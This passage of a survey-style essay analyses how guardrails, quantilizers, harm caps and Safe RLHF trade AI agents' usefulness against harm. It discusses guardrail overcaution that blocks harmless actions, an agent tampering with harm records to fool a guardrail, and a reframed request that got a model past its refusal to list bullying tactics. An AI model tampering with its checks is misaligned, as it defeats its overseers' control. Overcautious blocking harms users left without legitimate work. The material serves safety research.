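| 1 | 3.35 GB | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 15.5 GB | 0.82% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 65 GB | 4.6% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 200 GB | 10% | 100% |

Lowering q raises both usefulness and the ceiling on the probability of harm, so the principal can choose q to trade one off against the other. If losing files is as bad as failing to free 1,000 GB, the guaranteed net value is 2.35 at q = 1, 5.5 at q = 0.1 and −35 at q = 0.01, so the principal should choose 0.1. A principal who knew the actual harm probabilities would choose 0.001, where the net value is 100, but the quantilizer is meant for principals who know only that the programmers' overall harm probability is 0.1%.

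According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm. A strategy that takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution γ does will exceed the limit if all the harm comes from that action. To stay within the limit whichever actions cause the harm, a strategy must therefore keep the probability of each action a at or below γ(a)/q. The most useful such strategy raises the best-scoring actions to that maximum, which is what a quantilizer does. Varying q gives the best possible trade-offs between usefulness and the guaranteed limit on harm.

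Limiting each action's probability protects against rare harms much better than limiting the average change in behaviour. Developers often keep a trained model close to its starting point by penalising the KL divergence, which measures that average change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if the error in the agent's score always lies within a range of width M, a divergence of d can increase the average error by at most M × √(d/2). Suppose the score's only error is to ignore a harm worth 1 unit, so M is 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of about 2.3, for which this formula allows the harm probability to rise by 107 percentage points, while the quantilizer's own bound caps it at 1%.

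The formula is loose, as the paper acknowledges it can be, but that explains only part of the difference. An agent that raises the probability of one disastrous action from one in a billion to 1%, and otherwise acts as before, has a divergence of only 0.15. The quantilizer's divergence is fifteen times as large, but its probability of taking that action is at most one in 100 million.

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they have to choose repeatedly. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, each of which a programmer would take one time in 1,000, so the programmer causes the disaster one time in a billion. A quantilizer that uses q = 0.1 at every step could cause it one time in a million, which is 1,000 times as often.

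An agent could choose among whole plans instead of choosing at each step. The cap on the probability of harm would then apply to the whole deployment, but the agent would lose most of the usefulness. If a plan's quality is the sum of 1,000 independent, normally distributed step qualities, choosing from the top tenth of plans gains only about 1/32 as much as choosing from the top tenth at every step.

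The bound is also useful only if the trusted distribution rarely causes harm. If programmers cause harm 5% of the time, a ceiling of ten times that is 50%. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by conditioning a generative model appropriately and sampling from it. A simple approximation is to sample ten proposals from the model and take the one with the highest score, since no action can then be more than ten times as likely as it is in the model. But someone still has to show that the model's own proposals are rarely harmful, and training the model to complete tasks can change how often they are. A reply in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

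### A guardrail based on cautious theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that estimates how likely each action is to cause harm and rejects the action if a cautious estimate exceeds a threshold C. The estimate comes from a set of theories about how the world responds to actions. Each theory gives a probability that an action will cause harm. Each also has a prior probability of its own, which the system updates as it makes observations.

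Suppose an agent wants to delete an unfamiliar folder, C is 5%, and the system has three theories left:

| Theory | Current probability | Harm probability of deleting |
|---|---|---|
| The folder is disposable | 90% | 0% |
| The folder may contain originals | 9% | 20% |
| The folder contains the only copies | 1% | 100% |

The average harm probability is 2.8%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion. But if the middle theory is true, the real probability is 20%. The cautious guardrail uses the highest harm probability predicted by any plausible theory. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more likely theories. At α = 0.2, only the most likely theory qualifies, so the estimate is 0%. At α = 0.05, the middle theory also qualifies, which raises the estimate to 20%. At α = 0.005, all three qualify,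 and the estimate is 100%.

A principal who fully trusted the probabilities in the table would have good reason to use the average. The cautious estimate is for a principal who doesn't fully trust them, or who needs the cap to hold whichever theory is true.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates and have a prior probability above zero. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is never below the true harm probability for any action. This holds because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior, so it stays among the plausible theories.

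Bengio and colleagues also prove that if observations are independent and come from a fixed source, it is eventually enough to use the theory with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm (the middle one in the table). But the proof doesn't establish how many observations this takes, and an agent's observations are seldom independent, since its actions affect what it observes next.

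The guarantee covers all the estimates in a run at once, so δ doesn't grow with the number of actions, but the total probability of harm that C allows does. Over 1,000 actions, with δ at 1% and C at 0.001%, the probability of at least one harm is at most 2%. With C at 0.1%, the limit would be 101%, which guarantees nothing.

The experiment uses a bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine, here ten. Each arm has some of ten features. The agent knows which features each arm has but not which features produce rewards, so it starts with 1,024 equally likely possibilities. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls but ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm or if a single reward exceeds a limit, in which case the machine explodes and the agent dies. The limit is the average reward expected from the best arm. Because high rewards trigger the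 explosion, the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes to compare the cautious guardrails with one that used the average of the theories and one that used the true harm probabilities. With the true probabilities, the agent almost never died when C was sufficiently low, but it died often when C was 0.1. A perfect harm estimate can't make up for a lenient cap. If every pull had a harm probability of 0.1, the agent would die in 93% of full-length episodes. With the guardrail that used the average, the agent never died at low values of C, but at higher values it died often and generally earned less than it did with the true probabilities.

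The cautious guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it rejected few arms, so deaths were frequent. Allowing more arms increased rewards up to a point, but at a C of 0.1 the agent began to lose more reward from early deaths than it gained by taking risks. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, even when C was high, so both deaths and rewards were low. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as the average, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes with the reverse.

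A very cautious guardrail blocks so many actions because at least one plausible theory almost always predicts disaster. For the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence in this bandit, α must be below about 1 in 20,000, so all 1,024 theories count as plausible at the start. Under one of them, all ten features add to the reward, which would make most arms too dangerous to try. If the guardrail rejects every arm, the agent never gets the evidence that would rule that theory out. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions.

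With a large α, the guardrail could also seem more cautious than it was. It usually underestimated harm for pulls with a true harm probability of 50%, even though across all pulls it overestimated harm much more often than the theorem guarantees. The overestimates came mostly from safer pulls, where they produce false blocks (harmless actions that a check stops) without preventing any deaths.

The bandit has few enough theories that every probability can be computed exactly, which isn't feasible for a coding agent's environment. A neural network would have to approximate the probabilities, and the theorem doesn't cover its errors. An agent might also learn to find actions whose harm the network underestimates. The guardrails researchers have tested on language-model agents rely on such approximate judgements.

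Another difficulty is that the theories "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" make the same predictions while the records are accurate. If an agent tampers with the records, the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory. If α is small enough, the guardrail still uses both theories before this happens, so it can block the first act of tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

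### Limits for one answer and for a whole deployment

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, two of the same co-authors and a larger team, returns to the problem of accumulation and sets separate limits for one answer and for the whole deployment. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) by a set amount or more, compared with withholding it. An increase of 0.01 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.01. The limit for the deployment applies to the increase over a system that never answers.

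A deployment can exceed its limit on harm even if every answer stays within a limit of its own. Suppose the odds of harm start at one in a million, and each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds by just under its limit of 0.01. If the increases add up, the total is almost 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises the probability of harm to about 2%. To keep the total to at most 0.1, the limit per answer would have to be 0.0001.

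The paper acknowledges that it assumes a predictor with ideal probabilities would stay within the deployment limit. It says a real design would have to show how the effects of single answers combine. It suggests dividing the deployment limit among the answers in advance or keeping a running risk budget, but leaves schedules that adjust the limit over time to later work.

A limit on log-odds also permits different amounts of harm in different situations. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 adds about one in ten million to a probability of one in a million, but almost one percentage point to a probability of 10%. A principal who wants to cap the expected number of harms needs a tighter limit where the background risk is higher. The comparison with withholding also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, which may be wrong if the question is how to stop a failure already under way.

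The paper's main theorem states that the probability of training producing a predictor that would exceed the deployment limit is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of such predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and the second is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that both should be small because a dangerous predictor has to make many coordinated errors and training doesn't reward it for them. The theorem follows easily if one assumes a finite limit on the second number, but nobody can compute either number directly, and the paper reports no experiments.

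The paper illustrates the first number with a mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only if the predictor misjudged 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the probability that a predictor makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. This example is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is especially doubtful here because a predictor that underrates one kind of manipulation would probably do so with every user.

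### A price for abstaining and for checking

A guardrail that can only allow or block an action cannot resolve uncertainty about it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of checking first, and assigns a penalty to both checking and abstaining. The paper covers agents that act on information remembered from earlier sessions. In its example, an agent is about to ship a parcel to an address it stored sixty days ago. If the parcel contains printed documents, checking the address may be more trouble than an occasional mistake, but if it contains something valuable, the agent should check.

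Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, declining to ship has a loss of 1, and checking the address has a loss of 0.1 and is right 95% of the time. The table shows the expected loss of each choice.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Ship without checking | Check first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 200 | 20 | 1.1 | 1 |

At a loss of 1, the agent should ship without checking, because it should ship even if the check flags the address as wrong. At a loss of 20, the agent should check. The expected cost is 0.1 for the check, 0.14 for declining when the check flags an address, and 0.1 for the wrong addresses that the check misses. At a loss of 200, the agent should decline without checking, because even a confirmed address has a 0.6% chance of being wrong, which is too high. Wang and colleagues prove that the best choice moves from shipping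 to checking to declining as the loss grows, though checking is never best if it is too expensive. With these numbers, the agent should check when the loss is between about 2.5 and 152. If the check were perfect, the agent should check at any loss above 2.

Information is valuable here only if it can change what the agent does. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner would never check anything if it scored each check by how much it lowered the expected loss of a fixed action, because learning about an address doesn't change the average loss from shipping to it.

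The AMV-Guard system compares the risks of acting and abstaining, and also caps the risk of acting. It allows an action only if the expected loss is no higher than the expected loss from abstaining, the expected loss is also within a fixed limit, and the probability of a loss above that limit is below a cap. These conditions apply to each action separately, so a long session would still need its own limit on total risk.

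Wang and colleagues tested the system in two simulated environments, ToolSandbox and AppWorld, where some remembered facts were out of date. The harm column gives the share of cases in which the agent carried out a harmful action it had originally proposed. AMV-Static is a version that doesn't adapt its checks to earlier results.

| Environment | Policy | Harm | Checking cost | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
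| ToolSandbox | Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% |
| ToolSandbox | Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| ToolSandbox | AMV-Static | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| ToolSandbox | AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% |
| AppWorld | Always proceed | 19.0% | 0 | 35.5% |
| AppWorld | Check everything | 6.3% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
| AppWorld | AMV-Static | 8.4% | 2.66 | 30.5% |
| AppWorld | AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

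On ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard reduced harm and increased task success compared with proceeding without checks, and it still carried out every safe action the agent proposed. However, 7% of episodes involved harm when the count included the agent's mistakes in planning or in understanding the request. The AppWorld test used only the core of the system, which reduced harm by more than half but also lowered task success.

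An action may depend on two uncertain facts, so confirming either one alone isn't enough to allow it. In one comparison on ToolSandbox, a version that considered only one check at a time carried out 17% of the safe actions, while a version that could look two checks ahead carried out all of them. Neither version allowed a harmful action.

The system caused no harm on ToolSandbox, but in separate tests under unfamiliar conditions, its harm rate was 8% with unseen families of tools, 15% with unseen kinds of data and 10% with unstructured language. The system can check only the facts it recognises as relevant to an action, and it missed some relevant facts. It also needs someone to specify how bad each kind of mistake is, and the simulators don't measure consequences such as reputational damage.

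The harm estimates were fairly rough. After calibration, the predicted probability that a memory was wrong differed from the observed frequency by about 8 percentage points on average, down from 32. An error of that size wouldn't change the decision about the shipment with a loss of 20, because checking is best whether the chance of a wrong address is 2% or 18%. But a principal couldn't use such estimates to enforce a cap of 0.1% per action, let alone 0.001%, unless they were far more accurate for very small probabilities.

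## Whether lowering harm has to cost usefulness

Most of the rules described so far cost an agent some usefulness, and a simple argument suggests that restrictions can never increase it. If an agent already picks the best of its options, taking some of them away can't lead to a better choice. If the permitted options S are a subset of all the options F, then for any fixed measure of value U:

highest U in S ≤ highest U in F

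A rule that limits harm leaves the highest achievable usefulness unchanged if it still permits a best option. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a formal example in which a designer maximises total welfare and then adds limits, such as a minimum level of welfare for each individual. Each added limit either lowers the highest achievable welfare or leaves it unchanged.

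A stronger, informal version from a forum discussion is that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. The inequality doesn't imply this, because the best option may be a safe one. For example, if a safe agent has sorted a list correctly, an unsafe agent can't sort it any better. The claim is more plausible for open-ended goals such as making money, where extra permissions and resources nearly always help.

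### Goals that already count the harm

The forum version also assumes that the goal doesn't count the harm. In the earlier disk-space example, deleting unfamiliar folders frees 200 GB but has a 10% chance of losing important files. If only free space matters, banning this lowers the best result to the 50 GB freed by deleting old datasets. If the goal also counts losing important files as equivalent to losing 5,000 GB of space, deleting unfamiliar folders is worth 200 − 500 = −300, and deleting the datasets is worth −150. The best option is then to delete temporary files, which is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so banning the deletion of unfamiliar folders doesn't lower the best result.

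An agent that knew all of these numbers wouldn't need the ban. But suppose the agent wrongly estimates that deleting unfamiliar folders carries a 1% risk of harm. It will then value this option at 150 and choose it, although its true expected value is −300. With the ban, it deletes temporary files instead, for a value of 1. The inequality still holds, because the best possible value is 1 with or without the ban, but the ban raises the value the agent actually achieves.

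### Agents that fall short of the best

Errors like this are common enough that a principal can often reduce harm without giving up usefulness. In *ToolSafe* (2026), a guardrail that stopped the agent whenever it detected malicious instructions in the text the agent was reading made the agent safer but noticeably worse at finishing legitimate tasks. A guardrail that gave the agent feedback and let it continue improved both safety and task completion. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), the effect on usefulness also depended on the mechanism. Correcting the content of a model's answers on the server lowered their usefulness by 22.3%. Guardrails on agents' actions lowered the unsafe rate from 10.6% to 7.1%, while task completion stayed between 34% and 38%. Agents that fail most of their tasks are clearly not at the optimum, though a drop of a point or two in task completion could go unnoticed in that range.

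Feedback gives the agent information as well as restricting it, so these gains don't show that the restriction alone left usefulness intact. The same problem arises in a dispute about the safety tax, or "alignment tax". *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax can be below zero because some safety techniques also make models more capable. Its main example is training on people's ratings of a model's answers. It quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that such training made large models more capable, although models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some capability.

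A commenter replied that training would probably improve capabilities even more if raters were told to reward only helpfulness, and not harmlessness. Suppose a model scores 50 on usefulness before training, 80 after training for helpfulness alone and 75 after training for both. Training for both raises the score by 25 points, but the score is still 5 points lower than after training for helpfulness alone, and that 5-point difference is the relevant number for whether lowering harm reduces usefulness. The post's response to the comment was that the training changes much more than what a model refuses to do. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how much the harmlessness part reduces usefulness.

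Another commenter pointed out that a safety technique can make AI more useful even if safe transformative AI remains harder to build than dangerous transformative AI. The authors agreed. A negative tax in their sense gives companies a reason to adopt a technique, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting system is safe.

Some of the measured loss in usefulness comes from poor methods. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts safety training to changes that should not affect how the model handles general tasks, and the model lost almost no performance on seven benchmarks of general ability. Companies may also overlook safety methods that have no drawbacks for them. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* argues that companies weigh only the drawbacks and benefits of safety that they know about, so telling them about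 an option with fewer drawbacks can change what they do.

Once a principal has made the improvements that require no tradeoff and reached the frontier, lowering harm further reduces usefulness. For example, some testing makes a product both better and safer, but past a certain point more testing only delays it. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found a tradeoff with a guardrail trained to have plans revised instead of rejected. Agents completed many more legitimate tasks, but slightly more attacks succeeded. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reasonably concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other. Even a negative correlation between the two across trained models wouldn't show that the tradeoff is unavoidable, since better training might have improved both.

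### Approving programs in advance

Even a guardrail with unlimited time has to give up some usefulness to prevent harm. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper who reads each program an AI assistant writes and approves it only with checkable evidence that the program will never perform a forbidden operation. He proves that if the gatekeeper never approves an unsafe program, there are also safe programs it never approves.

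The proof uses programs that search for the solution to a puzzle and perform the forbidden operation only if they find one. Such a program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A gatekeeper who could approve every safe program and no others could therefore identify every search that never ends, and no procedure can do that. For example, one of these programs looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled.

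Longer rulebooks can cover more safe programs, but a sound rulebook of n bits always leaves out some safe program of about n bits. Limiting how long programs can run makes every program checkable in principle, but for some programs, a checker that is always right needs nearly as long as the limit.

This is a worst-case result and doesn't imply that much usefulness is lost. Simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggested that the problem comes from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. Wrongly blocking a program also loses little usefulness if nobody needed it. Pérez-Acle suggests that a gatekeeper should aim for a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none it must refuse, and leave the remaining programs undecided.

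If the gatekeeper can recognise the forbidden operation, it can also let the program run and stop it just before that operation. Safe programs then run as usual and unsafe ones do no harm. This doesn't work for a rule against revealing secrets, because one run doesn't show whether a different secret would have changed the output.

### Advice that an attacker can also read

A different tradeoff arises when the same help is useful to people with opposite aims. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. They then said they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them and asked what to watch for. The model listed tactics that would be just as useful to a bully.

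One way to test whether reducing harm must also reduce usefulness is to model a conflict between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both sides know the payoffs but may not be able to compute their best strategies. An AI can compute these strategies, but both sides can read its advice.

Suppose a defender can guard one of three targets and an attacker can strike one of them, without either seeing the other's choice. A guarded target suffers no damage. The defender's best strategy is to choose at random with the following probabilities, which keep the expected damage to 2 at most (the numbers are invented):

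| Target | Damage if unguarded | Probability of guarding it | Expected damage if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 6 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Website | 3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Printer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An attacker who learns these probabilities can see that the printer isn't worth attacking. He then has to divide his attacks between the database and the website so that the defender can't gain by guarding one more than the other. If he attacks the database with probability q, the expected damage is 3(1 − q) when she guards the database and 6q when she guards the website. These are equal at q = 1/3, so he should attack the database a third of the time and the website two thirds of the time.

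The same method works in larger games, apart from exceptional ones with ties. The hard part of finding the attacker's best strategy is working out which options it includes. The defender's best strategy shows which ones, and the attacker then only needs to solve a set of linear equations.

Mattsson and colleagues assume that the attacker can solve such equations and can compute anything the defender can. They prove that the following three conditions can't all hold:

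- In every game, the AI tells the defender enough to find her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the AI doesn't tell the attacker enough to find his.
- Both of them get the same advice and can interpret it.

If public advice lets the defender find her best strategy, the attacker can find it too and use it to compute his own. The AI can still meet any two of the three conditions (making its advice public, helping the defender and not helping the attacker), provided the attacker can't solve all the games unaided. It can advise the defender privately, publish her best strategy even though the attacker will use it, or say nothing, which helps neither of them.

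The computing limits in the theorem are strict. Ordinary computers can solve games of this kind in a reasonable time by linear programming, so an attacker with enough computing power may not need the AI. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a game that no known algorithm can always solve quickly. A defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker's best strategy depends on whether an exactly even split is possible, which the defender's best strategy reveals.

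### How large the tradeoff is

The theorem doesn't establish how much helpfulness an AI must give up to prevent a given amount of harm. Mattsson and colleagues leave open whether giving up a little helpfulness could prevent the harm completely. Their conditions allow the tradeoff to be very small, because an AI that withheld its advice on one game and published it on all the others would fail to help the defender only in that game.

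Harm in the theorem also means only that the attacker can find his best strategy. In the example with three targets, his finding it hardly matters to a defender who follows the advice, because his best mix does an expected damage of 2, the same as always attacking the database. But if a defender never saw the advice and guards each target equally often, her expected damage rises from about 2.2 against an attacker who picks targets at random to about 2.7 against one who uses the best mix.

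Mattsson and colleagues calculate exact amounts using games in which the players lack information instead of computing power. In one game, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and a defender and an attacker each choose one place to search. A player who alone chooses the right place gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both are right or both are wrong, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each player gets 1/2 on average. If advice tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always chooses correctly and the attacker does so half the time, so she averages 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4. If both know, both choose correctly and get 1/2 each. Shared advice therefore neither harms nor helps compared with silence, while advising the defender privately raises her average by 1/4.

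In another game, the AI can help the defender in public without helping the attacker. There are four equally likely situations. In two of them, the defender wins if she knows which situation it is, whatever the attacker does. In the other two, the attacker wins if he knows which it is, whatever the defender does. If the player who would benefit from knowing doesn't know, each side has an even chance. Revealing everything gives the defender a 1/2 chance of winning on average, the same as revealing nothing. If the AI reveals only the two situations in which knowledge helps the defender, she wins those and has an even chance in the others, for an average of 3/4. Private advice couldn't do better, because her own choice makes no difference in the other two situations, so the AI gives up no helpfulness by withholding what would help the attacker.

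Real advice can be split this neatly in some cases but not in others. When Mattsson and colleagues asked the model for an answer that would help only a sincere person, it suggested keeping notes and talking to a trusted colleague, which is more useful to a victim than to a bully. But a victim might also have benefited from the list of tactics. Finding the best information to reveal can be computationally hard even in simple security games.

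The alternative is to find out who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues mention vetting users, encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it, and asking questions that a real victim could answer easily. An attacker can make up a story or behave well for a while, so such checks work only if the AI can verify the answers or faking them is more trouble than the advice is worth. A developer could also make the advice less precise for everyone, but competition discourages this.

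### Harm that an agent does itself

The theorem concerns misuse, where someone uses the AI to hurt someone else, so it doesn't apply to an agent that deletes its user's files by mistake. Teaching the agent not to follow links out of a test folder doesn't benefit an attacker, and it need not make the agent worse at other tasks. The user and the company that sells the agent both lose from the accident, so the situation isn't zero-sum either.

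An agent that can't tell a link from a copy has to treat both the same way, much as an AI that can't identify an attacker has to give everyone the same answer. The parallel is loose, because the agent can often check which it has, and folders aren't usually set up to deceive it. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that works for strangers, such as one that looks for security flaws in software for anyone who asks.

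A misaligned agent whose goals are the opposite of its principal's creates a zero-sum conflict. This is why the hospital in Fudenberg and Liang's model faced a one-for-one tradeoff when inputs were unrestricted. But that tradeoff comes from uncertainty about the AI's aims, whereas Mattsson and colleagues assume that the AI aims to help the defender.

### When other people respond to a restriction

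The added-restriction argument also assumes that other people's behaviour is fixed. Mattsson and colleagues describe a non-zero-sum game in which that assumption fails. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, he launches a minor attack, which leaves her with a payoff of 2. Suppose she has an AI that knows her strength, can prove it publicly and acts in her interest. If she is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away and she gets 3. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. Her average payoff falls to −3.5. Requiring the AI to stay silent would raise it back to 2, because the attacker would no longer treat silence as a sign of weakness.

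Restrictions may also make companies more willing to deploy agents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes software that checks an agent's plans and actions against company policy. It can allow, block or change an action, narrow the agent's permissions, or ask a person for approval. Tallam argues that safety and usefulness are not opposed in the range that matters in practice, because no regulated company will let an unrestricted agent work on its real records, and an agent that nobody deploys is useless. Restrictions that make a company willing to deploy an agent would therefore make it more useful. Tallam accepts that rules make an agent less useful if they block too many legitimate actions or ask for approval too often.

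The argument is plausible for banks and hospitals, but Tallam hasn't tested it. Tallam defines a measure called deployment enablement, the share of intended uses in which a company can run an agent on its real systems, but gives no figures for it. The experiments tested only the core of the software, with a simulated agent. It worked out the right permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation and took about 5 to 15 microseconds per decision on average. This is evidence that the decisions themselves needn't slow an agent down, but not that companies would deploy more agents.

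To estimate the loss of usefulness, Tallam cites CaMeL, a different system that prevents some attacks by controlling where data can flow. An agent completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it. If all tasks are equally valuable, a company would need to use the protected agent for about 9% more work to make up the difference, for example 55 kinds of task instead of 50. Tallam predicts that extra deployment would more than offset the loss. This is almost certainly right for companies that wouldn't deploy an unprotected agent. But some users do run coding agents with full access, and they may only lose usefulness by switching to a protected one.

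Even where the prediction is right, there is still a tradeoff between reducing harm and increasing usefulness. In the table of coding-agent settings at the start, suppose L is 10,000. Full access then has a net value of −100, so a principal with no other option wouldn't deploy the agent. The sandbox with a reviewer has a net value of 40, so the principal deploys the agent if that setting becomes available. Usefulness rises from 0 to 90, but the probability of harm rises from 0 to 0.5% per task. The sandbox is safer than full access and more useful than not deploying, but it doesn't improve on either option in both respects.

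## Experiments that train models for both safety and helpfulness

A principal can also address harm and usefulness while training the model. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters give only one overall preference for each pair, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, one rater may prefer a refusal and another a thorough answer.

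*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% on overall verdicts. The researchers checked a sample of the judgements and approved at least 90% of the separate ones but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

### A limit on average harm

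Separate judgements make it possible to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. In Safe RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score R. The cost model gives it a harm score C, which should be above zero if the answer is harmful and below zero if it is harmless. Ideally, C would be at or below zero for every answer, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for everything a model might write. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average:

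maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The number d is a margin. With d = 0, the average harm score may be at most 0, and with d = 2 it may be at most −2. To enforce the limit, training puts a price λ on harm (a Lagrange multiplier) and maximises

average R − λ × (average C + d)

λ rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never drops below zero. It plays the same role as L in the table of coding-agent settings, except that the principal chooses the limit and training determines λ. Suppose a thorough answer has an R of 5 and a C of 2, while a refusal has an R of 1 and a C of −3. The thorough answer is worth 5 − 2λ and the refusal 1 + 3λ, so training favours the thorough answer until λ reaches 0.8.

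Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and went through three rounds of collecting judgements and training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. Raters judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. People also found the final model more helpful than the original, and its lead under Elo, the rating system used in chess, implies that they would prefer its answer about 89% of the time.

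The test prompts covered 14 kinds of harm and included some of the earlier attacks, so 2.45% is not an estimate of the probability of harm in ordinary use. Although both measures improved, training for safety may still have made the model less helpful than one trained for helpfulness alone, which is also the relevant comparison in the dispute about the alignment tax.

The experiment also compared the adjustable penalty for harm, λ, with seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate penalties of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. If training always found the best model for a given penalty, fixing λ at the right value from the start would give the same result as setting a limit on harm. The advantage probably comes from adjusting λ during training, because a penalty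 that suits a model that is harmful half the time is too high once nearly all its answers are harmless. However, a fixed penalty between those tested might have done just as well.

A limit on harm scores depends on the accuracy of the cost model, which matched human labels on about 86% of answers. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, attribute some of its errors to training on comparisons. Even if five answers are all harmless, one has to be ranked the most harmful, and the comparisons raise its score. Five answers come with five safety labels but ten comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer's score above zero. Pandit and colleagues also found that the cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". It rated one refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained both words. A language model trained against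 such scores could learn to avoid harmless answers.

Pandit and colleagues instead used labels alone to train a classifier that gives each answer a harm score from 0 to 1. Dai and colleagues had tried a safety classifier and found it much less effective at making the model harmless. The two teams disagree, possibly because they trained their classifiers on different data.

If scores from 0 to 1 are accurate probabilities of harm, a limit on their average is a cap on the probability of harm per answer, like those discussed earlier. But the limit no longer distinguishes a mildly harmful answer from a disastrous one, since neither can score above 1.

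Pandit and colleagues also replaced the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty that applies only while average harm is above the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a penalty of 1,000 per unit guarantees that the best solution exceeds the limit by at most 0.01, because the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh the 10 points of reward it could gain. In practice they used a moderate penalty, which gives a weaker guarantee. Human raters preferred their model's answers about 60% of the time. They acknowledge that their method still limits only average harm.

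### Rare severe harm

Suppose 99 of a model's answers have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of +50. The average is (−99 + 50) / 100 = −0.49, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 on the average score. A model that scores −0.4 on every answer has a worse average, although none of its answers is harmful. A stricter limit of −0.5 would rule out both models.

A cap of 0.5% on the probability of a harmful answer would allow only the second model, since the first has a harm probability of 1% and the second 0%. However, the cap would still exclude the first model if its one harmful answer scored +1 instead of +50. To account for both how often harm occurs and how bad it is, a principal could limit the average score of the worst answers, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The worst 5% of the first model's answers average (50 − 4) / 5 = 9.2, which is far above 0.

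*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different weakness of Safe RLHF, which is that the trained model may not meet the limit. The method, HC-RLHF, adds a test on data held back from training, and the model passes only if the test shows with high confidence that it meets the limit. Suppose the test uses 1,000 answers, of which 990 score −1 and ten score +50. The average is again −0.49, and the usual 95% upper bound on the true average is about −0.23, so the model passes. With 200 answers in the same proportions, the bound is about +0.10 and the model fails.

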